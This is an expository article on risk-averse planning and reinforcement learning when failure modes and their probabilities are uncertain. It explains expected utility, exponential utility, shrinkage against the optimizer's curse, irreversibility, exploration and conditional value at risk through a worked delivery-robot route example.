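# Risk-averse planning and reinforcement learning when it is uncertain what can fail

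## Planning a route when it is not known what can go wrong

Risk-averse planning studies how an agent should act when some outcomes are far worse than average and avoiding them requires giving something up. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a delivery robot or a program that recommends medical treatments. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes planning, where the agent starts with a model of its surroundings and uses it to work out a course of action, from reinforcement learning, where it starts without a model and derives its behaviour from samples of interaction. In both settings, the agent may have to enter poorly known places, where neither the frequency of a given mishap nor the full range of possible mishaps is known.

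### States, actions, policies and costs

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. At each step the agent observes its state s and picks an action a. The next state s′ is then drawn at random with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent incurs a cost c(s, a, s′). The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The modeller can often satisfy this assumption by including more information in the state. For example, if a robot's chance of a breakdown depends on its battery charge, the state must record charge as well as position.

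Many texts have the agent maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. A reward is a negative cost, and Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the results are the same under either convention.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The most general policies that Grand-Clément describes take the whole history of states and actions and return a probability for each available action. Such policies can be hard to store and hard to justify to the people who must follow them. For example, a doctor may not accept a treatment plan that depends on a random number generator. The simplest policies have one fixed action for each state. In a finite MDP with an expected discounted cost, at least one of these simple policies is optimal.

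A policy and the transition probabilities together determine the probability of every possible run, and therefore the probability distribution of the run's total cost, Z. A risk-neutral agent considers only the mean of that distribution, the expected cost E[Z], and picks the policy that minimizes it. When a run has no natural end, its total cost may be infinite, so modellers multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1. A trip that ends at its destination needs no discount.

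The usual way to find the best risk-neutral policy is dynamic programming. Let J(s) be the lowest expected cost of getting from state s to the end of the run. At the destination J is zero. Everywhere else

J(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [c(s, a, s′) + J(s′)].

The agent solves this equation backward from the destination and in each state takes the action that attains the minimum. The equation summarizes everything that happens after s′ in a single number, J(s′), which is an average.

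### A detour or a short cut

Suppose a robot can reach its destination by two routes. A known route costs 16 for certain, while a short route across unfamiliar ground costs 10 if nothing fails. The robot's designers have listed three failure types, which are distinct ways the plan can go wrong, each with its own probability and cost. The probabilities come from the robot's nominal model, which is its single best estimate and may be wrong.

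| Outcome on the short route | Nominal probability | Added cost | Total cost | Probability × total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Delay | 0.06 | 5 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Breakdown | 0.03 | 40 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Loss of the robot | 0.01 | 200 | 210 | 2.1 |
| Expected cost | | | | 13.5 |

The starting state of this small MDP offers two actions, "detour" and "cross", and J at the start is the smaller of 16 and 13.5. A risk-neutral agent therefore crosses, and saves 2.5 per trip on average.

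The distribution of costs on the short route is skewed, and no single crossing has the average cost of 13.5. Crossing has a lower cost than the detour on 96 trips in 100, since even a delayed robot incurs a cost of only 15. On the other four trips, the cost is 50 or 210. The loss of the robot, which has a one in a hundred chance, accounts for 2.0 of the 3.5 that failures add to the expected cost. The standard deviation of the cost is about 21 on the short route and zero on the known detour.

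### Chance and ignorance

The robot faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance that remains even when the probabilities are known. If the probability of loss is exactly 0.01, the robot still cannot know whether this trip will end in loss. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities or of the model, which means that the figure of 0.01 may itself be wrong. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. An observer learns the coin's bias more precisely with more flips, but the next flip remains just as random.

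Data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but data on rare failures accumulate slowly. If the true probability of loss is 0.01 per crossing, a series of 100 crossings passes without a loss about 37 per cent of the time. If it is 0.03, this still happens about 5 per cent of the time, so 100 safe crossings favour the lower figure without excluding the higher one. With a loss probability of 0.03, and the extra 0.02 taken from the no-failure case, the short route has an expected cost of 17.5, which is higher than the detour's. The robot could find out which figure is closer by crossing many more times, but it might be lost while doing so.

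Researchers disagree about how an agent should represent its ignorance. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car whose mass an engineer knows only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The mass affects how the car accelerates. Without information about which masses in that range are likelier, they argue, there is no logical reason to treat the mass as random. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) takes the Bayesian view. It uses Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 distinction between roulette lotteries, whose probabilities can be established by experiment, and horse lotteries, whose probabilities express somebody's beliefs. On this view, both kinds of probability obey the same rules, so an agent can use its beliefs about the car's mass just as it would use the known odds of a roulette wheel.

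Badings and colleagues accept the Bayesian treatment where the likelihoods are available, but they focus on the mixed case, in which transitions are random and the agent knows only that their probabilities lie in some set. The robot example is such a case, because the agent knows only that the probability of losing the robot is between 0.005 and 0.04. It cannot compute a single expected cost for the short route until it either assigns weights to the values in that range or adopts a rule that needs no weights.

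### Three degrees of ignorance about failure

In the mildest case, the agent knows every failure type and its probability. This is true in games of dice and roulette, and nearly true of a route that a fleet of robots has crossed a million times. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of expected utility for such options in the 1940s. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes the theory as having one subjective element, how strongly the agent desires each outcome. The outcomes and their probabilities are given.

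The agent knows less when it can list the failure types but is not given their probabilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory handles this case by letting the agent supply its own probabilities, so that its beliefs are subjective as well as its desires. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the theory with a conservationist who is considering releasing a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She lists two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it will not, and might give the first a probability of 0.9. She does not have to derive that number from a record of past releases. Under the theory, her probabilities only have to be consistent with one another, so if she gives the first possibility 0.9, she must give the second 0.1.

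But her list omits the possibility that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Steele and Stefánsson use the term limited awareness for cases like this, where the agent has left out a possibility that bears on the choice. Savage's theory does not address this problem, because it takes the list of possible states of the world as given. In Australia in the 1920s, the moth did wipe out the cactus, but other pest controls imported into the country ended badly. A person can omit a possibility because science has not discovered it yet or because she forgot it, and the effect on the decision is the same. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) makes the corresponding distinction for machines, between known unknowns, which are uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns, which its models do not capture.

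The robot's table could have the same kind of gap. Suppose a hot motor can set fire to dry grass, and nobody thought of it. The expected cost of 13.5 then leaves out an outcome whose cost might be far more than 210, and estimating the three listed probabilities more carefully will not correct the error.

The chance that the next observation belongs to a type never seen before is called the missing mass, and it can be estimated even when nobody knows what those types are. I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953, now known as Good–Turing, which is the share of observations whose type has occurred exactly once. If a robot has made 200 crossings and two failure types have each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next crossing brings a new type of failure is 2/200, or 1 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues,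 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. Its procedure computes an upper limit on the missing mass after each test. The limits all hold simultaneously with a confidence that the developer chooses in advance, so the developer can check the limit after every test and stop once it is low enough. On a collection of coding-agent sessions with 538 categories of failure, the version that relies on correct failure labels took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new type was below 10 per cent.

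The method of Li and colleagues requires a lot of testing for a modest guarantee, which holds only if the test cases come from the conditions of eventual use, or from conditions whose difference from those is known and limited. Tests in a paved yard give no such guarantee for a marsh, because the robot never encounters a marsh in the yard. The method also bounds only how often a new failure will appear, not how severe it will be. A 1 per cent chance of an unlisted failure adds 0.05 to the expected cost if the failure costs 5, and 20 if it costs 2,000.

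### Worst-case, risk-neutral and risk-averse control

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) traces the history of two long-established approaches to decisions under uncertainty, worst-case and risk-neutral, and of a third between them, risk-averse. The worst-case approach minimises the largest cost that disturbances within stated bounds can cause. It has been very successful in aerospace, and it works well when engineers can state the bounds with confidence, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. The risk-neutral approach minimises the expected cost and is the classical objective of both stochastic control and reinforcement learning. The risk-averse approach accepts a higher expected cost in exchange for less exposure to bad outcomes. It originated in economics, with Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 work on utility and Harry Markowitz's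 work in the 1950s on trading a portfolio's mean return against its variance. In control, it began in the early 1970s with exponential utility, a criterion under which the weight of a cost grows exponentially with its size; the first solution in English for MDPs with finitely many states dates from 1972. Researchers later found close links between exponential utility and worst-case design. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, took its modern form in the early 2000s and has since become the second most common criterion in work on autonomous systems, after exponential utility.

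The two older approaches choose different routes for the robot. A worst-case agent takes the detour because the worst listed outcome of crossing costs 210, and it would do so even if the chance of losing the robot were one in a billion. A risk-neutral agent crosses, and would be indifferent between this short route and one that always cost 13.5. Wang and Chapman see that indifference as the main limitation of the risk-neutral approach, which ignores everything about a distribution of costs except its mean. Many people would share their concern in Rigter's medical example, where an aggressive treatment has the best outcome for most patients but badly harms a minority. A patient may reasonably prefer a milder treatment with slightly worse results for the majority.

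Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, lists robust optimisation and risk-sensitive objectives among the methods for a world that contains unknown failure modes. These methods are meant to change what an agent does, but showing that the change is an improvement takes a separate argument. For the robot, the detour costs 2.5 more than the nominal average of crossing. That extra cost could be justified if the probability of loss is higher than 0.01, the robot is worth more than 200 to its owner, or the ground holds a failure that is missing from the table. In each of these cases, better figures could lead a risk-neutral agent to take the detour. An agent that accepts every figure in the table and still takes the detour is following a different decision rule, which needs its own justification.

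## When expected utility alone tells an agent to avoid unfamiliar ground

Under expected utility theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a utility, weights the utilities by the outcomes' probabilities, and takes the action with the highest total. When outcomes are costs, disutility is simpler to use. It is a number that rises with the cost, and the agent takes the action with the lowest expected disutility. A risk-neutral agent is the special case whose disutility equals the cost.

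Expected utility theory can recommend that an agent avoid unfamiliar ground, but only with a further premise about that ground, for example that failures there are more likely, more harmful or impossible to undo. Such a premise may hold for some routes but not others. The theory does not count ignorance of what can go wrong as a risk in itself, so ignorance alone is not a reason to keep to familiar ground.

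### Ignorance of a probability is not enough

Let q be the chance of losing the robot on the short route, and assume that any increase in q lowers the probability of no failure by the same amount. The expected cost of crossing is then 11.5 + 200q, which is 13.5 at the nominal q of 0.01, compared with 16 for the detour.

Suppose the robot does not know q. It thinks the ground is equally likely to be sound, with q = 0, or soft in places, with q = 0.02. Crossing costs 11.5 on average if the ground is sound and 15.5 if it is soft, so the expected cost is 13.5, the same as with a known 1 per cent chance of loss. The distribution of costs for one crossing is also the same, because the overall chance of loss is 1 per cent in both cases. Every utility function, however risk-averse, therefore gives the two cases the same expected utility. An agent that prefers the known 1 per cent shows ambiguity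 aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Expected utility theory rules out this preference, but some of the theory's critics defend it.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) shows where a dislike of ignorance could enter an agent's calculation. The agent holds a belief over several possible MDPs. Under ordinary expected utility, it applies its utility function to the total result of each run, then averages over runs and models. It can instead work out the expected result in each model and apply the utility function to those expectations, so that only disagreement between the models counts as risk. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis favour this second rule for applications such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. However, the rule departs from ordinary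 expected utility, and it would not change the robot's route in this example, since the two expectations, 11.5 and 15.5, are both below 16.

Over many trips, uncertainty about q can even raise the robot's chance of survival. If q is known to be 0.01, the robot survives 50 crossings with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If q is equally likely to be 0 (sound ground) or 0.02 (soft ground) and stays the same throughout, the probability is ½ + ½ × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.68. The probability is higher because each extra crossing on soft ground adds less to the chance of loss than the one before, since the robot may already be lost. Safe crossings are also evidence of sound ground, so after 50 of them the robot should raise its probability that the ground is sound from 0.5 to about 0.73.

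### Likelier or costlier failures

The simplest sufficient reason to avoid the crossing is that its expected cost is higher than the nominal model implies. The detour becomes the better choice once corrections to the model add more than 2.5 to that cost. The two routes tie, for example, if the chance of loss rises from 1 to 2.25 per cent. A failure missing from the robot's list also raises the expected cost. It produces a tie at a probability of 1.25 per cent if its cost is 200, and at only 0.0125 per cent if its cost is 20,000.

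Ignorance matters here because it can change the average of the agent's beliefs. If the robot knows only that the chance of loss is between 0.5 and 4 per cent, and considers every value in that range equally likely, the average is 2.25 per cent, at which the robot is indifferent between the two routes. If it gives slightly more weight to the upper half of the range, it takes the detour.

Beliefs about rare failures also tend to be lopsided, because a probability cannot fall below zero. A designer whose best guess is 1 per cent can overestimate the chance of failure by at most one point but underestimate it by many. If she gives odds of four to one that the chance is 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent, her average is 2.8 per cent and the expected cost of crossing is 17.1, so the detour is better even for a risk-neutral agent. This result depends on her average being high enough, and not knowing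 the chance of failure does not by itself make it high.

### When large costs count more than in proportion

An agent may also accept every number in the nominal model but still object to the spread of outcomes. *Utility-Based Planning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) introduces this idea with Bernoulli's St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2ⁱ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss i. Its expected prize is infinite, yet most people offer only around ten dollars for a ticket. Bernoulli proposed that people judge the lottery by its expected utility, and that utility grows more slowly than money. Someone with 1,000 dollars whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would pay at most about 11 dollars.

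A utility function with this bend is concave. For costs, the equivalent is a convex disutility, under which the second hundred units of cost hurt more than the first hundred. Exponential utility, applied to costs, gives the disutility exp(λc). The parameter λ sets the degree of caution, and its unit is one over the unit of cost. The agent can convert the result back into a cost through the certainty equivalent,

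CE = (1/λ) · ln E[exp(λZ)],

which is the sure cost that the agent regards as exactly as bad as the uncertain total cost Z. For the robot's short route it comes to the following.

| λ | Certainty equivalent of crossing | Choice (detour = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 13.5 | cross |
| 0.001 | 13.7 | cross |
| 0.005 | 15.0 | cross |
| 0.0071 | 16.0 | about equal |
| 0.01 | 17.9 | detour |
| 0.02 | 32.8 | detour |

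At λ = 0.0071, the agent would pay about 4.35 to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing 200, a little more than twice the expected loss of 2. An owner who would pay that much for insurance should therefore send the robot by the detour.

For small λ, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, an expansion that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also give in terms of rewards. The approximation is poor for the robot. With a variance of about 437, it puts the switch to the detour near λ = 0.0114, well above the true value, because it ignores the distribution's skew, which here comes from the rare loss that most concerns the cautious agent.

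Choosing λ is harder than calculating with it. In *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) use the example of insurance for a car worth 10,000 dollars. Going without costs the owner 237.50 dollars on average, and a policy with a 2,000-dollar deductible costs 272. A risk-neutral owner declines the policy, while an owner with an exponential utility buys it once λ passes a threshold between 0.00008 and 0.00009 per dollar. Few car owners could state their own λ. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh count the difficulty of eliciting utilities among the main drawbacks of the approach.

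Convex disutility adds no penalty for unknown probabilities, so a known 1 per cent chance of loss counts exactly as much as an uncertain chance that averages 1 per cent. It favours familiar ground only where rare, large losses are more likely on unfamiliar ground.

### Exponential utility in planning

An agent that makes a series of decisions needs to stay cautious from step to step. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) gives a method for doing this with exponential utility. It uses value iteration, which works backward one step at a time, for processes of limited length. For processes of unlimited length, it uses policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

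Most other utility functions make the problem harder, because the best action can depend on how much the agent has already spent. Koenig and Simmons show this with an agent whose disutility is the square root of its total cost. This agent is risk-seeking, though less so as its costs grow. It must choose between a sure cost of 0.48 and an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. It should gamble if it has already spent 0.10, but take the sure cost if it has already spent 1.00. The agent is in the same state both times, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot be right in both cases.

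Exponential utility avoids the problem because of what Howard and Matheson call the delta property. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome of a gamble adds the same amount to its certainty equivalent. Costs already paid therefore raise all the options equally, and the agent can ignore them. If W(s) is the lowest expected disutility from state s onward, then W equals 1 at the destination, and everywhere else

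W(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(λ c(s, a, s′)) · W(s′).

This is the risk-neutral equation from the previous section with a product in place of a sum. For other utility functions, the planner can add the missing information, the cost so far, to the state. Bäuerle and Rieder show in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that the general problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP, though one with a much larger set of states.

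Koenig and Simmons also apply the method to a route problem similar to the robot's. On a grid, one path takes 13 minutes and passes slopes that the agent can slide down but not climb. Another takes 15 minutes and avoids them. When every move works as intended, all agents take the 13-minute path. When moves sometimes carry the agent sideways, it may slide down a slope and have to retrace part of its path. More risk-seeking agents tolerate less reliable moves before switching to the 15-minute path, and an extremely risk-seeking agent never switches, because the best case on the shorter path is still 13 minutes.

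At the cautious extreme, exponential utility turns into worst-case planning. As λ grows without limit, the certainty equivalent of the robot's crossing approaches 210, the cost of the worst listed outcome. Trouble can begin well before that limit if the agent can repeat a failed action indefinitely. In a further example from Koenig and Simmons, a gripper needs one minute per attempt to stack a block and fails with probability p. The expected disutility of stacking is

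(1 − p) · exp(λ) / (1 − p · exp(λ))

as long as p · exp(λ) is below 1, and infinite otherwise. With exp(λ) = 2, a gripper that fails 40 per cent of the time has a certainty equivalent of about 2.6 minutes, against a mean of 1.7. A gripper that fails 60 per cent of the time and one that fails 90 per cent of the time both have infinite disutility. The agent cannot choose between them, although the former is plainly better. Caution of this strength stops being a guide to action exactly where the agent has only poor options.

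*Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different complication, which comes from discounting. Because discounting shrinks later costs, the agent's effective caution at step t is λγᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. The best policy can therefore change over time even though the environment does not. Suppose a robot with λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95 faces the same choice of routes at different times, and each crossing counts as a single step. The robot takes the detour up to step 6 and crosses from step 7 onward.

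Earlier methods turned this into a risk-neutral problem with a continuous state and usually had no rule for when to stop computing. Zhang and colleagues work on the original problem and compute policies that change only during the first N steps. N grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so a much more precise answer needs only a few more steps. Their method makes the drift in caution manageable, but a designer still has to decide whether the agent's caution should change over time even though the ground stays equally dangerous.

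### Estimates that are too good to be true

A robot that picks the route with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The best of many noisy estimates is likely to have a favourable error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. If three options have equal true value and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the option that looks best falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about 2.

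The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the chosen option is then more often the best one, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction that attributed the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first printed, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

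Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value before the estimate came in. A 2007 paper on multilevel decision trees used a similar analysis, according to its co-author's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If the prior and the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and s respectively, the revised estimate is a weighted average that gives the raw estimate weight b = τ² / (τ² + s²) and the prior mean the rest. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimates toward the prior mean.

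Suppose routes in the robot's region have a mean cost of 20 with a standard deviation of 5. This time the familiar route's cost is also an estimate, though a precise one.

| Route | Raw estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight on estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 16 | 1 | 0.96 | 16.15 |
| Untested | 14 | 10 | 0.20 | 18.8 |

The untested route's estimated cost was 2 lower than the other route's before shrinkage and is 2.65 higher after it. The order changes because the errors are unequal. If both estimates were equally noisy and shared one prior, shrinkage would move them toward 20 in the same proportion and preserve their order. Shrinkage can change the ranking of unfamiliar routes because their estimates usually have larger errors.

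A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. One box has a nearly exact label of 50. The other nine have noisy labels, the highest of which is 60, but each of them holds 45 coins. Choosing the box labeled 60 therefore gives up five coins.

The argument needs a prior, which the agent may be able to estimate from past experience. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving language model prompts, fits one prior to the measured gains of all its candidate changes and shrinks each gain toward the common mean. A robot's operators could do the same with the costs of earlier first crossings of unfamiliar ground, if the new ground resembles the old.

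Shrinkage can do harm if the prior is wrong. In the simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), estimates shrunk toward a common prior mean got worse as the true average moved away from it, while unadjusted estimates did better. In the robot's case, the untested route looks worse than the familiar one after shrinkage only if the prior mean is above about 16.5. With a prior mean of 12, the same formula puts the untested route at 12.4 and the familiar one at 15.85, which makes the case for crossing stronger than it was with the raw figures. The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to avoid untested routes only when the agent has reason to believe that they are usually worse than estimated.

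### Failures that cannot be undone

Some failures leave an agent unable to continue. One way to represent how bad they are is to give them infinite disutility. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, do this to maximise expected utility among only those plans whose total reward stays above a fixed limit in every possible run. They point out that infinite disutility violates the continuity axiom of expected utility, which requires that some mixture of the best and worst options be exactly as good as a middling one. A mixture that includes an infinitely bad outcome is always worse than the middling option.

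Infinite disutility also fails to rank options when none is perfectly safe. If the detour has a one in a million chance of losing the robot, both routes are infinitely bad. Ermon and colleagues note that all plans that break the limit receive the same value, even though some may be much worse than others.

A finite calculation is more useful. Suppose each delivery brings in 26, so that the detour earns a net 10 and the short route 12.5 on average. The cost of 200 covers the robot and its parcel, but the robot cannot be replaced, so losing it also ends all later deliveries. With a 1 per cent chance of loss per crossing, the extra 2.5 is worth taking only if future deliveries are worth less than 250 in total. Working backward from the last delivery shows that the robot should take the detour while at least 24 deliveries remain, including the current one, and cross for the final 23. If its owner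 could replace it for the 200, it should cross every time.

Irreversibility is thus a strong reason for caution when the agent has much to lose later, but a weak one near the end of its working life. The agent must count everything the failure would prevent, which the robot's table of costs for a single trip leaves out. If it does, it doesn't need a separate rule that forbids irreversible acts.

### One hidden cause that strikes a whole fleet

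A company that sends 100 robots across the same ground on the same day, instead of just one, also has to consider whether they could all fail together. Each robot may have an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost, or there may be a 1 per cent chance that recent rain has turned the ground to mud and all 100 will sink. Either way, the company loses one robot on average, and the expected cost of crossing is 1,350, against 1,600 for the detour, so a risk-neutral company crosses in both cases.

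The two cases are very different for a company with a slightly concave utility function. Suppose it has exponential disutility with λ = 0.0001, which adds only 0.02 to the certainty equivalent of a single crossing. If the losses are independent, the certainty equivalent for the fleet is 1,352 and the company sends the robots across. If the losses share a cause, it is about 1,760 and the company chooses the detour. The average cost is the same in both cases, but a 1 per cent chance of a cost of 21,000 is much worse for this company than 100 independent 1 per cent chances of a cost of 210.

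A shared but unknown probability has a similar effect. Suppose an owner replaces every robot lost over 50 crossings, and the chance of loss on each crossing is either known to be 1 per cent or equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent on all of them. The expected cost of the losses is 100 in both cases. At λ = 0.0071, their certainty equivalent is about 217 when the chance is known and 337 when it is not, because soft ground would raise the chance of loss on all 50 trips. Not knowing the chance therefore makes the crossings worse for a cautious owner who pays for replacements, even though it improved a single robot's odds of surviving all 50.

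Repeating a gamble independently does not remove the need for caution either. Koenig and Simmons suggest that an agent facing the same gamble very many times can go by the gamble's expected value, whatever its attitude to risk, if it cares only about its final wealth. Their suggestion holds for the average cost per trip, which settles near its mean, but the spread of the total cost keeps growing. Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of independent crossings add up, so an owner who refuses one crossing should also refuse a hundred.

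### When exploring beats avoiding

The main counter-argument is that a robot which always takes the detour never finds out whether it needed to. The value of information is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can learn something before it chooses. This value is zero when nothing it might learn would change its choice. A robot that believes the chance of loss is either 0 or 2 per cent should cross in both cases, so it has no reason to survey the ground first.

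The position is different if the robot thinks the chance of loss is either 0 or 5 per cent, with equal odds. Crossing then costs 11.5 or 21.5, an average of 16.5, so the detour, at 16, is better for a single trip. If a drone could show in advance which chance applied, the robot would cross when it was 0 and take the detour when it was 5 per cent, at an average cost of 13.75. The survey is therefore worth up to 2.25 for one trip and up to 112.5 for 50.

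Without a drone, the robot can learn by crossing. Suppose its owner can replace it for the 200 and sends robots across until one fails to return, then always uses the detour. Compared with taking the detour from the start, this saves 4.5 per trip if the ground is sound and costs an average of 5.5 more per crossing, until the first loss, if it is bad. Exploring has the lower expected cost only if ten or more trips are planned, and over 50 trips it saves about 62 on average.

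If the robot cannot be replaced, losing it reveals that the ground is bad but leaves no robot to use that information. With deliveries still worth 26 each, crossing this ground is then never worthwhile, however many trips remain. There is therefore a good case for exploring when the agent will face the same choice many times, the result could change what it does, and it can recover from a failure. A more cautious agent needs a stronger case to explore, and in the experiments of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, risk-averse learners explored less.

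*Is risk aversion really irrational ?*, a LessWrong forum post by kilobug (2012), argued that every unresolved gamble makes later planning harder because the planner has to allow for each possible outcome. Readers replied that an agent could count this burden as one more downside of the gamble. One added that the burden depends on how long the result takes to arrive, so it is no reason to avoid risks that resolve quickly.

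The company with 100 robots can do better than sending them all across or all round. If the mud that day would sink either every robot or none, the company can send one ahead. If that robot comes through, the other 99 follow, and if it sinks, they take the detour. This lowers the expected cost from 1,350 to about 1,158. The shared cause that made a simultaneous crossing so dangerous also lets the company learn from one robot what would happen to the rest.

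## Conditional value at risk: definition, calculation and rivals

An owner who wants a cautious robot may be unable to state a disutility function but find it easy to say that she worries about the worst one trip in ten. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) turns that concern into a number for the agent to minimise. It is a risk measure, a rule that reduces a distribution of costs to a single figure. The mean and the largest possible cost are also risk measures, and CVaR covers the range between them. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh consider risk measures easier to elicit than utilities.

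### Value at risk and the average beyond it

CVaR builds on an older measure, value at risk (VaR), which is the lowest cost that the agent will exceed with probability at most α:

VaR(α) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }.

On the robot's short route, the cost exceeds 10 with probability 0.10 and exceeds 15 with probability 0.04. VaR at level 0.05 is therefore 15.

VaR at level α is the cost at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins, and CVaR is the mean cost over that fraction. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define CVaR equivalently as the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. The worst 5 per cent of crossings are the 1 per cent in which the robot is lost, the 3 per cent that end in a breakdown, and 1 percentage point of the 6 per cent that are delayed. Their mean cost is (0.01 × 210 + 0.03 × 50 + 0.01 × 15) / 0.05 = 75.

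A common shortcut is to average all costs at or above VaR. This works for continuous distributions but fails here, because the worst 5 per cent of outcomes includes only some of the delays. Averaging all costs of 15 or more gives 45, and averaging only those above 15 gives 90. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes the general case as a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the losses above it. For the robot the weights are one fifth and four fifths, and 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 90 is again 75.

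| Level α | VaR of crossing | CVaR of crossing | Choice by CVaR (detour = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 14.4 | cross |
| 0.58 | 10 | 16.0 | about equal |
| 0.30 | 10 | 21.7 | detour |
| 0.10 | 10 | 45 | detour |
| 0.05 | 15 | 75 | detour |
| 0.02 | 50 | 130 | detour |
| 0.01 | 50 | 210 | detour |

For any α of 0.1 or more, the worst fraction α of trips contains every failure and some ordinary crossings. Failures add 3.5 to the expected cost of a trip. CVaR averages over only the worst fraction α, which raises that addition to 3.5/α, so CVaR equals 10 + 3.5/α. At α = 1 this is the mean, 13.5. When α is below 3.5/6, or about 0.58, CVaR exceeds the detour's cost of 16 and the robot takes the detour. Very mild caution is enough to change the route because the detour costs only 2.5 more than the average crossing.

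### Opposite conventions for the level

Authors disagree about what the level refers to. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) use the probability of staying below the threshold, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, so their 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 in the table above. They also use α for the threshold itself. A reader who took their 0.95 to mean the worst 95 per cent of crossings would get a CVaR of 13.7, barely above the mean, instead of the intended 75. Majumdar and Pavone are inconsistent within one paper, where the formula averages the worst fraction α but the text describes it as the upper (1 − α)-tail.

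The sign convention also varies. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh work with rewards, so their worst outcomes are the lowest and their agent maximises CVaR. The measure is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk or tail value at risk.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Sorting outcomes is easy for one route with four possible costs, but a planner comparing thousands of plans needs something quicker. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is the answer to a small minimisation problem:

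CVaR(α) = minₜ { t + E[(Z − t)⁺] / α },

where (Z − t)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds t, or zero if it does not.

We can understand the formula by imagining that the owner sets aside an amount t before the trip and pays 1/α for each unit of cost beyond it. Setting aside one more unit costs her 1 and saves her 1/α whenever the cost exceeds t. This is worthwhile as long as the probability that the cost exceeds t is greater than α, so the best t is the VaR. For the short route at α = 0.05, her expected total is 80 at t = 10, 75 at t = 15 and 82 at t = 50. The minimum occurs at the VaR of 15 and equals the CVaR found above by sorting.

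The planner can search over plans and t together, without first finding each plan's VaR. It can also replace the expectation with an average over simulated runs. If the cost is linear in the decision, as with the shares in an investment portfolio, the task becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve at very large scale. Rockafellar and Uryasev's proofs assume that the loss distribution has no jumps, but the robot's does. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete losses and shows that CVaR keeps its good properties there.

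Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising variance, VaR or CVaR selects the same portfolio if losses are normally distributed and the investor's required average return is a binding constraint. This is because all three measures then increase with the standard deviation. But they disagree when costs are far from normal, as the robot's are, with a large spike at 10 and a small one at 210.

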